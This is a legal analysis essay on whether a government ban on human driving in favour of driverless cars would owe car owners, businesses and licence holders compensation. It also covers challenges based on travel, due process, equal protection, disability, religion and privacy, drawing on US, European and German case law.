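If the right exists, the court asks whether the government physically appropriated the property. If so, the government must pay, however small the loss and however good the reason. *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982) concerned a New York law that made landlords accept cable television equipment on their buildings. The boxes and wires took up very little room, but the Supreme Court found a taking because they occupied the building permanently. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), it also found a taking in a California rule that let union organisers onto farms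 for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court distinguished taking property for the government or someone else from restricting how owners use their own property. A ban on human driving looks like a restriction, because neither the government nor anyone else takes the car.

A restriction can still be a taking if it destroys all the property's value. David Lucas paid $975,000 in 1986 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, and two years later the state forbade him to build houses on them. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a rule denying an owner all economically beneficial use of land requires compensation, unless older property or nuisance law already barred that use. The Court also remarked that, because states have traditionally controlled commerce closely, an owner of personal property (movable goods) "ought to be aware of the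 possibility" that a new rule might make it worthless. This suggests that the *Lucas* rule protects land but not cars.

A car owner would point out that the Court qualified this in the same sentence, saying it was true "at least" of property whose only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. That describes a brewer's stock of beer better than a family car, which is useful because it takes people to work.

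If the property keeps some value, or the *Lucas* rule doesn't apply, the court turns to *Penn Central Transportation v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower of more than fifty storeys above the station. The Supreme Court considered three factors: how much money the owner lost, how far the rule upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of action the government had taken. It found no taking, because the owner could keep running the station and earn a reasonable return. Courts apply these factors case by case, and owners seldom win.

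### Beer, trees, feathers and raisins

Peter Mugler built a brewery in Kansas in 1877, when brewing was legal, and the state banned it a few years later. The brewery was worth $10,000 for making beer and no more than $2,500 for anything else. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court refused him compensation. It reasoned that a state does not take property by forbidding a use it considers harmful to the public, because the owner can still use the property for lawful purposes. The Court also rejected claims over liquor that people had bought or made before national Prohibition.

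*Miller v. Schoene* (1928) went further, because the owners had done nothing harmful and lost the property itself. Virginia ordered them to cut down their red cedar trees, which can carry a fungus that ruins nearby apple orchards. The state paid $100 towards the felling and nothing for the trees. The Court accepted that when a state could not save both kinds of property, it could choose the one more valuable to the public. A state that banned human driving would argue that it was saving lives, which is a stronger reason than saving orchards.

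In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), federal rules barred traders from selling artefacts made with eagle feathers, even those they had acquired before federal law protected the birds. The Court found no taking, partly because the traders could still keep the artefacts, move them and give them away. A ban on reselling old cars would probably not be a taking for the same reason if the owners could still drive them.

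The strongest precedent for car owners is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal programme to support raisin prices required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government without charge, 47% of it in one year. When the Horne family refused, officials sent trucks to collect the raisins, then fined the family about $480,000 for the missing fruit and more than $200,000 for disobeying. The Court held that the programme was a physical taking and said that the government must pay when it "takes your car, just as when it takes your home". But it kept the distinction between taking goods and regulating their use, and left the *Lucas* remark intact.

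### Maryland's ban on trigger devices

The closest modern comparison is *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), decided by the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and four neighbouring states. In 2018 Maryland made it a crime to own bump stocks and similar devices, which make a gun fire faster. Owners faced up to three years in prison, even if they had bought their devices legally. The statute exempted owners who obtained permission from the federal firearms agency, but the agency said it had no authority to process the applications and would return them. Owners had about five months to get rid of the devices, and the state offered no compensation.

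The court ruled for Maryland by two votes to one. The majority found no physical appropriation, because the law did not require anyone to hand a device to the state or to a third party. It also refused to apply the *Lucas* rule to personal property. The majority quoted the Supreme Court's qualification about goods held for sale, but relied on the broader point that owners should expect regulation in fields the state has long controlled. It considered few goods more heavily regulated than these.

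Judge Julius Richardson dissented. He started from an owner's traditional rights to possess, use and dispose of property. Maryland's owners had lost all three, whereas the feather traders in *Andrus* had lost only the right to sell, and Richardson called the law "a blunt chop through the bundle of rights". He thought it made no difference that the state had not collected the devices. In *Pumpelly v. Green Bay* (1871), a dam flooded a man's land, and the Supreme Court found a taking though nobody else had acquired the land. Richardson reasoned that a state ousts people from their property just as surely when it orders them to get rid of it on pain of prison. He also rejected the argument that owners could keep their rights by sending the devices to another state.

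Richardson's reasoning is persuasive about a ban on possession, since it's hard to see why an owner who must destroy a thing deserves less compensation than one who must hand it over. But it wouldn't cover most versions of a driving ban. Owners who can't drive on public roads could still keep their cars, sell them, give them to relatives or drive them on private land. On Richardson's own reading of the cases, that is a restriction on use, to be judged under the more lenient *Penn Central* test. The owners in *Maryland Shall Issue* never argued *Penn Central*, so the decision doesn't show how that test would apply.

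### Bump stocks and the law at the time of purchase

The federal government banned bump stocks a few months after Maryland did. A gunman in Las Vegas had used them to kill 58 people in 2017. Congress had banned private possession of new machine guns in 1986, and in December 2018 the Department of Justice interpreted that ban to include bump stocks. Owners had until 26 March 2019 to destroy or surrender the devices.

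A Kentucky gun dealer and another owner sued on the day the department issued the rule, and they destroyed their bump stocks before the deadline. They lost in 2021 in *McCutchen v. United States*, decided by the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most large money claims against the federal government. The court held that the owners never had a right to keep the devices, so it did not decide whether there had been a physical appropriation. The 1986 statute was older than any of the bump stocks in question, so every buyer's ownership was subject to it. Between 2008 and 2017 the firearms agency had issued ten letters approving such devices, but its handbook warned that it could correct its letters if they proved wrong.

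The lower court had argued more broadly that a rule protecting public safety under the police power is not a taking. The Federal Circuit declined to endorse that argument, noting that the Supreme Court has said "public use" extends as far as the police power. If no action under the police power could be a taking, the government would hardly ever have to pay for taking property for public use. One judge would have accepted the broader argument anyway, at least for dangerous and unusual weapons.

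*McCutchen* would not help a state against people who own cars today. They bought their cars when the law allowed people to drive, and the Federal Circuit distinguished a specific earlier prohibition from a general power to regulate later. But the court's reasoning suggests how a legislature could reduce future claims. If a statute passed now allowed people to drive cars sold after 2030 only until 2045, buyers of those cars would know when their right to drive them ended, and would have little to claim at that point. The price of those cars would probably fall to reflect the limit.

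In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected the bump stock ban, holding that a rifle with a bump stock is not a machine gun and so the 1986 statute had never covered the devices. The owners in *McCutchen* had accepted, for the purposes of their claim, that the rule was valid. The *McCutchen* court's reasoning about earlier prohibitions still stands, but the people who obeyed the rule had destroyed property that the statute let them keep.

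### Whether later decisions have changed the picture

Since 2020, courts have addressed when owners must be compensated mainly in cases about gun magazines that hold more than ten rounds. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit rejected a compensation claim against California's ban because the state acquired nothing and owners could modify or sell the magazines. The court reaffirmed that ruling in *Duncan v. Bonta* (2025) after the Supreme Court ordered it to reconsider the case. The federal appeals court in Boston rejected a similar claim in 2024.

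In its *Brief in Opposition* (2025), the California Department of Justice told the Supreme Court that every court to consider such a claim had rejected it. That is a slight overstatement. Judge Richardson's dissent cites a 2017 decision in which a federal trial judge in San Diego found that California's ban was probably a taking, and an appeals panel upheld that order the next year. Still, no federal appeals court now requires payment for a ban of this kind.

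The Supreme Court could change that. The California Rifle & Pistol Association (2025) asked it to decide whether a state may deprive people of lawfully acquired property without paying. According to NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, the Court put off deciding whether to take the case, and did so more than twenty times. *Supreme Court on AR-15 and Magazine Bans* (2026) listed the request as still pending in late August. The Court has agreed to hear two challenges to bans on semi-automatic rifles and set the argument for 2 December, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 11/30/2026* (2026). Those cases concern the right to bear arms rather than compensation.

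That right may keep courts from answering the compensation question. In July 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia struck down New Jersey's magazine ban under the Second Amendment, so it did not need to decide whether the ban was also a taking, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Third Circuit Strikes Down New Jersey’s Restrictions on Semi-Automatic Rifles* (2026). If the Supreme Court does the same, its ruling will give car owners no guidance on compensation, because the Constitution has no equivalent clause about cars.

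State constitutions add some uncertainty. About half of them also require payment for property "damaged" for public use, although courts have applied that word mostly to land. Maryland bars retrospective laws that remove vested rights, even if their purpose is sensible. The Fourth Circuit found that the trigger ban was not retrospective, partly because the legislature had passed it months before it took effect. A driving ban that started on the day the governor signed it would be easier to challenge.

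### Four rules applied to one old car

Suppose someone owns a ten-year-old car worth $9,000 that can't drive itself. The table gives the likely result under four rules.

| Rule | Owner's loss | Compensation due | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sales of new human-driven cars | None, and the car may gain value | No | Almost certain |
| Road ban with ten years' notice | About $1,100 in today's money | No | High |
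| Immediate road ban | Up to about $8,300 | Probably not | Moderate |
| Compulsory surrender to the state | The whole car | Yes, about $9,000 | Very high |

A sales ban leaves the owner free to drive and resell the car. If the ban raised used-car prices by 30%, the car's value would go from $9,000 to $11,700, and the owner would have nothing to claim.

With ten years' notice, the car would lose most of its value through age before the ban began. If it lost 15% a year, it would be worth about $1,800 by then. At a 5% interest rate, a $1,800 loss in ten years is equivalent to about $1,100 today, or 12% of the car's current price. Courts have refused to compensate much larger losses, including Mugler's 75%.

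The outcome is hardest to predict for the immediate ban. If the whole country adopted it at once, the car might fetch $700 for scrap and parts, so the owner would lose $8,300, or 92%. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking that cut the value of one man's land from $800,000 to $60,000, also about 92%. The Court still cites the case. If only one state banned driving, the owner could sell the car in another state and lose much less.

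The expectations factor favours the owner more. Someone who bought a car in 2016 reasonably expected to drive it until it wore out, since new safety standards have nearly always applied only to new cars. The state would answer that motorists know the government can change the rules of the road and that nobody owns the road. The Federal Circuit used similar reasoning in *Conti v. United States* (2002), when it refused to compensate a swordfisherman for a federal ban on his type of net. He still owned his boat and nets but had no property right to fish in federal waters.

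The character of the action supports both sides. The ban would protect other people from injury, and everyone who gives up driving would also gain from safer streets. But it would forbid something the state had licensed, and it would treat careful and dangerous drivers alike. An immediate ban also looks less reasonable than one that lets people keep their current cars until they wear out. The state would probably win, but a judge troubled by a 92% loss could rule for the owner without departing from precedent.

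A legislature has to consider how much the state could owe as well as how likely it is to lose in court. If a state's ban made five million cars worthless and each owner lost $8,300, a defeat would cost about $41 billion. Repealing the ban would not cancel the whole debt, because the Supreme Court held in *First English* (1987) that the government must pay for the time a taking was in effect.

*Horne* covers compulsory surrender almost exactly. The state would owe each owner the car's market value at the time of the taking. It couldn't save money by banning driving first and then collecting the cars at $700 each, because courts generally ignore price changes caused by the government's own project. But owners could not demand the cost of a replacement, and $9,000 would not buy a driverless car.

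The main exception is for property connected with an offence. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court let the state confiscate a car that a man had used to meet a prostitute, without compensating his wife, who co-owned it and had not known about the offence. A state might therefore try to make owning an ordinary car an offence and let owners scrap, export or surrender it. The Fourth Circuit's reasoning would support the state, and Richardson's would support the owner. But a court could easily distinguish a family car from a bump stock, because millions of people own cars and use them lawfully every day.

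An order to disable manual control by software update would affect a different group, the owners of cars that can already drive themselves. They would keep a working car that had lost little of its value, so *Penn Central* would probably not help them. An owner might cite *Loretto* and argue that the new code physically occupies the car, but the analogy is weak because *Loretto* concerned equipment bolted to a building's roof. Owners with a contract promising manual control might do better suing the carmaker.

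### Losing a business or a licence

Businesses would usually recover even less than car owners. In *Holliday Amusement v. South Carolina* (2007), a distributor had a lawful business in video poker machines before the state banned possessing them. The Fourth Circuit held that the company had always known the legislature might act against gambling. Car dealers and driving schools could argue that nobody in their trade expected a ban. But a driving school would keep its building and could sell its cars outside the banned area, and courts rarely treat lost customers as property the government has taken.

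Even when the government takes property, it seldom pays for the business that depended on it. The army took a family's farmland in Maryland for a weapons testing ground, which ended the family's business of growing and canning a special kind of corn. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court let the family keep the payment for the land but awarded nothing for the business. Employees are in an even weaker position. A lorry driver whose job disappears loses a living, but the state has not acquired the job, which was a contract with an employer.

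A driver's licence gives no better claim for compensation, because the holder can't sell it and the state can withdraw it. Any other constitutional protection for the licence would be a matter of liberty and fair procedure. In *American Pelagic Fishing v. United States* (2004), a company had spent about $40 million fitting out a trawler for mackerel and herring before Congress cancelled its fishing permits. A trial court awarded it roughly $37 million. The Federal Circuit reversed, holding that the company had no property right to fish in those waters and so none to use the ship there. The government could make the same argument about public roads against a trucker who had borrowed $150,000 for a new cab, though the size and suddenness of the loss would give the trucker a stronger *Penn Central* claim than someone with a $9,000 car.

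Taxi medallions are a harder case, because people could buy and sell them. A medallion is a city permit to run a taxi, and cities limited the number, so the price rose. In New York it passed $1 million around 2014. Then Uber and similar companies put thousands of cars without medallions on the streets, and within a few years the price fell below $200,000. Many owners were drivers who had borrowed heavily to buy one.

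Taxi owners sued several cities for letting this happen, and lost. In *Illinois Transportation Trade Association v. Chicago* (2016), Judge Richard Posner wrote for the federal appeals court in Chicago that a medallion gives its owner the right to operate a taxi, but not a right to be free of competition. He reasoned that a city that licenses a coffee shop may also license a tea shop next door. The same court rejected a claim from Milwaukee, where permits had sold for up to $150,000 before the city removed its cap. Courts reached similar results in Minneapolis, Miami and Newark.

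Those rulings make it nearly certain that a city owes taxi owners nothing for letting robotaxis compete with them, but they don't settle whether it would owe them compensation under a mandate. If owners could put driverless cabs on the road under their existing medallions, they would keep the right that Posner described and lose only the use of their present cars. If the city cancelled the medallions and gave all the business to robotaxi companies, it would take away the right itself. Owners who bought at a city auction would then have an especially sympathetic case, because the city would be cancelling permits it had sold. A court might still say that a permit is only permission, which the city may withdraw.

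A legislature may choose to pay people in any of these groups even when no court would order it to.

### European law

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries. Article 1 of its first protocol entitles everyone to "the peaceful enjoyment of his possessions". A state may take property in the public interest, under conditions set by law, and may control its use in the general interest. The European Court of Human Rights asks in each case whether the state struck a fair balance between the community's needs and the individual's rights.

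When a state deprives someone of property, a fair balance normally requires payment reasonably related to its value. If the state only controls how the property is used, compensation is one of several considerations, along with notice and the reasons for the rule. A road ban would almost certainly count as control of use. Britain banned most handguns in 1997 after the school shooting at Dunblane and paid owners for the guns they surrendered. A dealer, Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd, complained that it had also lost its business. The Court rejected the complaint in 2000. It treated the ban as a control of use that struck a fair balance, and it did not regard expected future income as a possession.

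The Court has been more generous than American judges to people who lose a licence. In *Vékony v. Hungary* (2015), a shopkeeper lost his right to sell tobacco when Hungary turned the trade into a state monopoly. His application for one of the new concessions failed, and the state offered him no compensation. The Court found a violation, citing Hungary's hasty change to the law and the burden it had placed on him. A European taxi driver who lost a permit under a rushed mandate could rely on this case.

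Germany's Federal Constitutional Court divided the country's nuclear phase-out into parts that required compensation and parts that did not. A 2002 law capped the electricity each nuclear power station could still produce. In October 2010 parliament extended the stations' operating lives by an average of twelve years. Within months of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, parliament withdrew the extension and set a closing date for every reactor, the last at the end of 2022. Three energy companies, E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall, complained to the court.

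The court ruled in December 2016 that the phase-out was lawful. It held that the state had not expropriated the plants, because expropriation under German law requires the state to acquire the property for a public purpose. The Fourth Circuit gave a similar reason for finding no physical taking in Maryland. But the German court also considered whether the limits on the owners were proportionate without some compensation, and found that in two respects they were not.

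RWE and Vattenfall would not be able to use all their electricity allowances from the 2002 law before the closing dates, while their competitors could. The law that set those dates also gave no compensation to companies that had invested in their plants because of the 2010 extension, after parliament passed it and before the government changed course in March 2011. The court did not require payment for the extra operating years themselves, because they were a political grant that the companies had not earned through their own investment.

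Parliament had until June 2018 to fix the law, and in 2020 the court found its attempt inadequate. In 2021 the government settled with four companies for about €2.4 billion, more than half of which went to Vattenfall.

Applied to cars, the German reasoning would probably allow a road ban with long notice and no payment, because most owners would have used up the value of their cars by the time it took effect. The strongest claims would arise if parliament promised that people could drive until 2045 and later moved the date to 2035. Anyone who bought a car between the two decisions because of the promise would be in much the same position as the companies that upgraded their reactors during the winter of 2010.

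## Answering claims of liberty and equal treatment

Someone who wins a claim about liberty or equal treatment can overturn the ban, or at least stop the state from applying it to them, whereas an owner who wins a property claim gets money and the ban stays in force. Courts would apply only rational-basis review to most liberty and equal-treatment claims, and a state with good crash data would usually win. These claims are much stronger when a ban leaves someone with no way to travel, or when the state exempts some people but not others.

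| Claim against a state ban | Likely result | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Right to drive | State wins | The claimant has no other way to travel |
| Right to a hearing | State wins | Officials decide cases one by one |
| Unequal burden on poor people | State wins | The claimant can't afford any transport |
| Disability discrimination | Uncertain | The claimant drives an adapted car and no robotaxi can carry them |
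| Religious objection | State wins under the First Amendment alone | The state exempts other people, or has its own religious freedom act |
| Privacy | State keeps the ban | Police read journey records without a warrant |

### The right to travel

The US Constitution doesn't mention travel, but the Supreme Court has long protected movement between the states. In *Saenz v. Roe* (1999), it struck down a California law that limited newcomers' welfare payments in their first year to what their previous state would have paid. The Court said the right to travel lets citizens enter and leave other states, requires states to treat visitors as welcome, and entitles people who settle in a new state to the same treatment as its other residents. A state that let its residents drive their old cars but turned back visitors in similar ones would probably lose in court. A ban that covered everyone would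 be much easier to defend.

Courts have held that the right to travel between states does not include a right to drive. California declined to renew Donald Miller's licence, which he had held for 23 years, because he refused on religious grounds to give the state his social security number. He argued that this violated his right to travel. In *Miller v. Reed* (1999), the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument because a burden on one mode of transport is not a burden on travel itself. The court quoted its own earlier remark that a rich man can choose a limousine while "a poor man may have to walk". Lawyers call the rule the single-mode doctrine.

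State courts have taken the same view. In a 1981 case about drivers who refuse an alcohol test, the Supreme Court of California accepted that car travel was an important part of life in the state, but would not apply strict scrutiny to a six-month suspension. In *Tolces v. Trask* (1999), a father lost his licence over unpaid child support, a reason unrelated to his driving. A California appeals court held that the suspension only limited his choice of transport.

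Gillespie (2016), in *Shifting Automotive Landscapes*, criticises the doctrine as a legal fiction that treats any available transport as good enough, when 86% of American commuters drive to work and public transport doesn't reach more than half of the country's jobs. He wants courts to recognise a right to drive and apply strict scrutiny to limits on it. He notes that some early courts treated the freedom to use the roads as fundamental, but the rulings he cites date from 1890 and 1898, when hardly anyone owned a car. History has become more important to such claims since *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which ended the constitutional right to abortion. In that case, the Supreme Court required rights the Constitution doesn't list to have deep roots in the country's history. States began licensing drivers within a few years of the first mass-produced cars, so the history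 favours regulation.

Gillespie's proposal would also protect motorists less than it first appears to. He uses "drive" to include riding in a self-driving car, and he mainly wants everyone to have access to personal transport. A state could satisfy the right he proposes with a cheap and reliable robotaxi service, even for people who would rather drive themselves.

The broader liberty claim that the state may not force people to trust their lives to a machine is hard to reconcile with *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), in which the Supreme Court upheld a $5 fine for refusing a smallpox vaccine. Requiring robotaxis would be less intrusive, because the vaccine entered the body and a person who distrusts robotaxis can still walk or cycle.

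### Someone with no bus and no robotaxi

Suppose a state bans human driving everywhere, and a woman lives thirty miles from the nearest town, where no bus or robotaxi goes. The usual cases don't fit her situation, because each concerned one person who lost a licence while everyone else kept driving. Rhode Island's highest court, which the Ninth Circuit quoted in *Miller*, called the claim of a right to drive "utterly frivolous" because the man could still take public transport or ride with a licensed driver. Under a statewide ban, nobody could legally give this woman a lift. In *McGue v. Sillas* (1978), a drink-driving case, a California court similarly relied on the fact that the rule caused expense and inconvenience but didn't effectively deny anyone transport.

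She could also cite *Tarhuni v. Holder* (2014), a case about the government's no-fly list that Gillespie points to. The Constitution doesn't ordinarily guarantee any particular form of transport, but a federal judge in Oregon accepted that air travel is practically the only way to go abroad. The Supreme Court has said that a law burdens the right to interstate travel if it actually deters such travel, and the law deters the woman if she can't reach the state line.

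The state would answer that someone challenging the requirement mostly wants to make local trips, such as to a shop or a doctor. Federal courts disagree about whether the Constitution protects travel within a state, and the Supreme Court has left the question open since 1974. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, thought it would be meaningless to protect travel between states but not within them. In *Lutz v. City of York* (1990), the Third Circuit recognised a right to move freely around one's own town, "even by automobile", but still upheld a Pennsylvania city's ban on cruising (driving repeatedly round the same streets). The Fifth and Seventh Circuits have declined to protect local travel in the same way.

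Her chances therefore depend partly on where she lives. In a favourable court she would probably win an exemption for herself and people in her position, and the ban would still apply to everyone who had another way to travel. A state could avoid the lawsuit by applying the ban only where a substitute exists.

### Whether each driver must get a hearing

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deprive people of liberty or property without due process of law, which often means a chance to be heard. The leading case on licences is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell v. Burson* (1971). Paul Bell was a clergyman who drove between three rural communities. According to Lexplug's *Bell v. Burson*, a five-year-old girl rode her bicycle into the side of his car, and her parents claimed $5,000. Bell was uninsured, so Georgia law required the state to suspend his licence unless he put up security for the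 claim, and no official could consider whether the crash was his fault. The Court held that Georgia had to give him a hearing on his possible liability before suspending the licence.

Later cases narrowed the right to a hearing before losing a licence. In *Dixon v. Love* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court let Illinois revoke a truck driver's licence for repeated traffic convictions before holding a hearing, because courts had already established the offences. Two years later it let Massachusetts suspend the licence of anyone who refused a breath test on arrest, also without a prior hearing.

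All these people lost their licences because of something officials believed they had done. A general ban would not accuse anyone, and the Supreme Court has treated general rules differently since 1915. Colorado had raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40%, and an owner complained of having had no chance to object. In *Bi-Metallic Investment v. State Board of Equalization*, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a state can't hear everyone affected by a rule that covers so many people, and that their protection is their power over the politicians who make it. Seven years earlier, the Court had required a hearing for Denver owners whom the city charged individually for paving a street. A ban on all human driving resembles the citywide tax increase.

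A driver with a perfect record might argue that the legislature has presumed them dangerous and refused to let them prove otherwise. This argument briefly worked in the 1970s. In *Vlandis v. Kline* (1973), the Court struck down a Connecticut rule that classed some university students as non-residents for as long as they studied there, even if they could prove they had become residents. But two years later it upheld a rule that denied certain Social Security benefits to widows who had married less than nine months before the husband's death. Congress had used the rule to catch sham marriages, and the Court accepted that Congress didn't have to investigate each marriage. A legislature could similarly argue that it doesn't have to test each motorist against software.

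Hearings would become necessary again if the law made case-by-case exceptions. If a statute let people keep driving when they had "no reasonable alternative", officials would have to judge each application, and anyone they turned down could demand reasons and a way to challenge the decision. If 1% of the country's roughly 240 million licensed drivers applied, officials would have 2.4 million cases to decide. An exception for designated areas would cover many of the same people without individual decisions.

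### Poverty and equal protection

A ban on human driving could leave people who can't afford a driverless car unable to get to work, while hardly affecting those who can. The Equal Protection Clause gives poorer households little help. In *San Antonio v. Rodriguez* (1973), parents challenged the Texas system of paying for schools partly through local property taxes. Their poor district spent $356 per pupil, while a rich one nearby spent $594. The Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four, holding that wealth does not trigger strict scrutiny as race does and that education is not a fundamental right under the Constitution. Since courts don't treat driving as a fundamental right either, a challenge to a driving ban based on poverty would get rational-basis review.

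The *Rodriguez* majority left room for some claims based on poverty. It distinguished earlier cases in which poor people couldn't pay for something at all and so went without it, such as a convicted man who couldn't buy the transcript he needed for an appeal. The Texas children still had schools, though worse ones. Someone who couldn't afford any transport after a ban would be closer to the convicted man. But courts have mostly confined this reasoning to criminal justice and elections, so the claim would be unlikely to succeed.

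Cases about licences suspended for debt show how poor drivers fare in court. In 2018 a federal judge in Tennessee struck down the state's practice of revoking licences over unpaid court debts without asking whether the drivers could pay. The judge reasoned that people who can't drive to work are less able to pay what they owe, so the practice defeated its own purpose and failed even rational-basis review. In *Fowler v. Benson* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Tennessee and Michigan, upheld a similar Michigan law by two votes to one. It thought the state could rationally use the threat of suspension to make people pay, and the Tennessee ruling did not stand after that decision.

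Even the Tennessee judge's reasoning would do little against a driving ban. Suspending a licence is an indirect way to collect a debt, but a driving ban directly removes the risk it targets, whoever is driving. Low-income drivers would have a better argument if the state sold exemptions, such as an expensive permit to keep driving. The state would struggle to explain why paying made a driver safer, though a court might accept that it wanted to reduce the total amount of human driving.

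Careful drivers could complain of unequal treatment too. Massachusetts used to make state police officers retire at 50. Robert Murgia had passed a thorough medical examination four months before the state retired him, and he sued. In *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976), the Supreme Court accepted that he was fit for the job but upheld the rule, because fitness generally declines with age and a legislature may draw an imperfect line. The same reasoning would probably protect a rule denying licences to people born after a certain date.

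A motorist also could not defeat a ban on human driving by pointing out that the state still allowed motorcycles, or human driving in the next county. The U.S. Supreme Court held in its 1979 decision on the Massachusetts breath-test law that due process does not require an "all or nothing" approach to the danger from drunk drivers, and courts generally let legislatures deal with a problem in stages. Courts would also apply rational-basis review to a ban that burdened Black neighbourhoods more heavily, for example because robotaxi companies served them badly, unless the challengers proved that legislators intended that result.

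### Disability law

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) gives disabled people more protection than the Constitution does. It forbids states and cities to discriminate against them. A state must also make reasonable changes to its rules when a disabled person needs such changes, unless they would fundamentally alter what the state is trying to do.

Supporters of driverless cars often, and rightly, cite the benefits for disabled people. In 2012 Google filmed Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, riding in one of its cars to a dry cleaner and a taco restaurant, and he said such a car would let him go where he needed to, when he needed to. But Douma, Lari and Andersen (2017), in *The Legal Obligations, Obstacles, and Opportunities for Automated and Connected Vehicles*, point out that these cars are no use to disabled people who can't get in or out of them or tell them where to go.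 Allowing AI operation without requiring it also brings these benefits, so they support a mandate only if banning human drivers would lead companies to serve more places or charge less.

Some disabled people would lose a great deal under a ban on human driving. For example, a woman who uses a powered wheelchair may drive a van with a ramp and hand controls, but most robotaxis can't carry her chair. Federal rules don't require taxi companies to buy accessible saloon cars. They do require human taxi drivers to help stow folding wheelchairs, but a robotaxi has nobody aboard to help. She could ask the state to let her keep driving as a reasonable change to its rules. The state would say that the ban's purpose is to end human driving, but few people would qualify for such an exception, so she would have a good chance of getting one where no accessible service existed.

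Her case would be even stronger if losing the van forced her into a nursing home. In *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999), the Supreme Court held that unnecessarily keeping disabled people in institutions can itself be discrimination. Douma and colleagues describe how that ruling pushed states to improve transport for people living in the community. A state could reduce its risk of losing such a case by requiring robotaxi companies to run enough accessible vehicles before the ban began.

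### Religious objections

Donald Miller also objected on religious grounds to disclosing his social security number. He belonged to no church, but he believed that using one number in many dealings creates a false copy of a person, and that giving it out was close to a sin. The Ninth Circuit ruled against him under *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not excuse people from a neutral law that applies to everyone. A law that banned human driving to prevent crashes would normally qualify.

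The Amish have done better under a statute. In 2013 Fillmore County, Minnesota, began requiring modern septic systems for household wash water. The Swartzentruber Amish, one of the most traditional Amish groups, said their religion forbade the technology. They offered to filter the water through basins of wood chips, as some other states allow. The county asked a court to order them out of their homes if they did not install septic systems within six months. State courts sided with the county, but in *Mast v. Fillmore County* (2021) the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back for reconsideration.

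Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in a concurring opinion that the county had shown a good reason for septic rules in general, but that the law required a good reason for refusing an exception to these particular families. He also noted that Minnesota let campers, hunters and the owners of rustic cabins pour water they had carried by hand straight onto the ground, and that the state needed a compelling reason to deny the Amish the same flexibility.

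In *Mast v. County of Fillmore* (2023), the Minnesota Court of Appeals ruled against the county because it lacked evidence. Nobody had tested the Amish families' water. The figure of 100 gallons a day for each household came from conversations in 2013, and the trial judge had assumed that at least 36 households objected, although only four people had sued. An expert's general evidence that such water contains bacteria was not enough.

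*Mast* does not apply directly to driving, because the families relied on the Religious Land Use and Institutionalized Persons Act, which covers rules about land and the treatment of prisoners. But the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 imposes the same strict test on the federal government, and more than half of the states have similar laws. Objectors could therefore use the *Mast* reasoning against a federal ban anywhere in the country, but against a state ban only in states with such laws.

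Exceptions can also bring back strict scrutiny where no such statute exists. In *Fulton v. Philadelphia* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a rule is not generally applicable under *Smith* if officials may grant exceptions at their discretion. Earlier that year, in *Tandon v. Newsom*, it said that a state must justify treating any comparable secular activity better than religious exercise. If a state let farmers, collectors and film crews keep driving, it would have to explain why a religious objector's driving was more dangerous than theirs.

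The Amish would lose less from a ban on driving cars than most Americans, because traditional groups such as the Swartzentruber don't own or drive them. But many Amish people hire neighbours to drive them to work or to a doctor, and a driverless service that required a smartphone might be no use to them. A ban that extended to horse-drawn buggies would be far more serious. The Los Angeles Times' *Court sides with Amish in case that pits septic tank rules against* (2023) describes an older ruling in which Minnesota's highest court dismissed traffic citations against 14 Amish people who refused to display a safety emblem on their buggies. The court ultimately relied on the state constitution and accepted lanterns and reflective tape as an adequate substitute.

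To keep buggies off the road, a state would need figures on how often buggies injure other people, since a slow buggy mostly endangers the people in it. Figures for human drivers in general would not be enough. The state would have a better case against someone who wanted to drive a two-tonne car because they believed it was wrong to let a machine make decisions about life and death. But it might struggle to tell sincere objectors from people who merely like driving. In Fillmore County, officials argued that the families' limited use of telephones showed their objection was contrived, but the trial judge disagreed. One objector adds very little risk to the roads, so a state would have to show how many more were likely to come forward.

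### Recorded and refused journeys

A person can drive an old car somewhere without telling anyone, but a robotaxi company knows where each ride began and ended, and often has video of the passengers. Charles Cooke, a writer for *National Review*, warned that a robotaxi would be "a telescreen on wheels". Reason's *Will the Government Ban Human Driving?* replies that phones, payment cards and toll tags already record most people's movements, so robotaxis would add little. Newer cars that people drive themselves can also collect this data. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of selling data on its customers' locations and driving without proper consent, some of which insurers used to set prices.

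A claim that the mandate itself violates privacy would probably fail. In *Whalen v. Roe* (1977), the Supreme Court let New York keep a computer file of everyone who received certain prescription drugs, partly because the state guarded it carefully. Riders would have a stronger claim about what the government could do with the journey records.

Under the traditional rule, people lose constitutional protection for information they share with a company. The Supreme Court limited that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which required police to get a warrant for the phone-location records of a suspected robber. The Court reasoned that people need a phone to take part in modern life, so they don't really choose to share where they have been. The Ninth Circuit did not extend that reasoning to electric scooters in *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* (2022). The city made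 rental companies report where every scooter went, and the court ruled that riders had no constitutional claim because they had chosen to rent a scooter from a company that tracked it.

A mandate would weaken that answer. If a state forbade people to drive, a rider could argue that the state had left them no choice but to use a car that records every trip. The claim would be strongest if the law required companies to send all their records to the police, or let officers search them without a warrant. Police in San Francisco have already used warrants to obtain robotaxi video.

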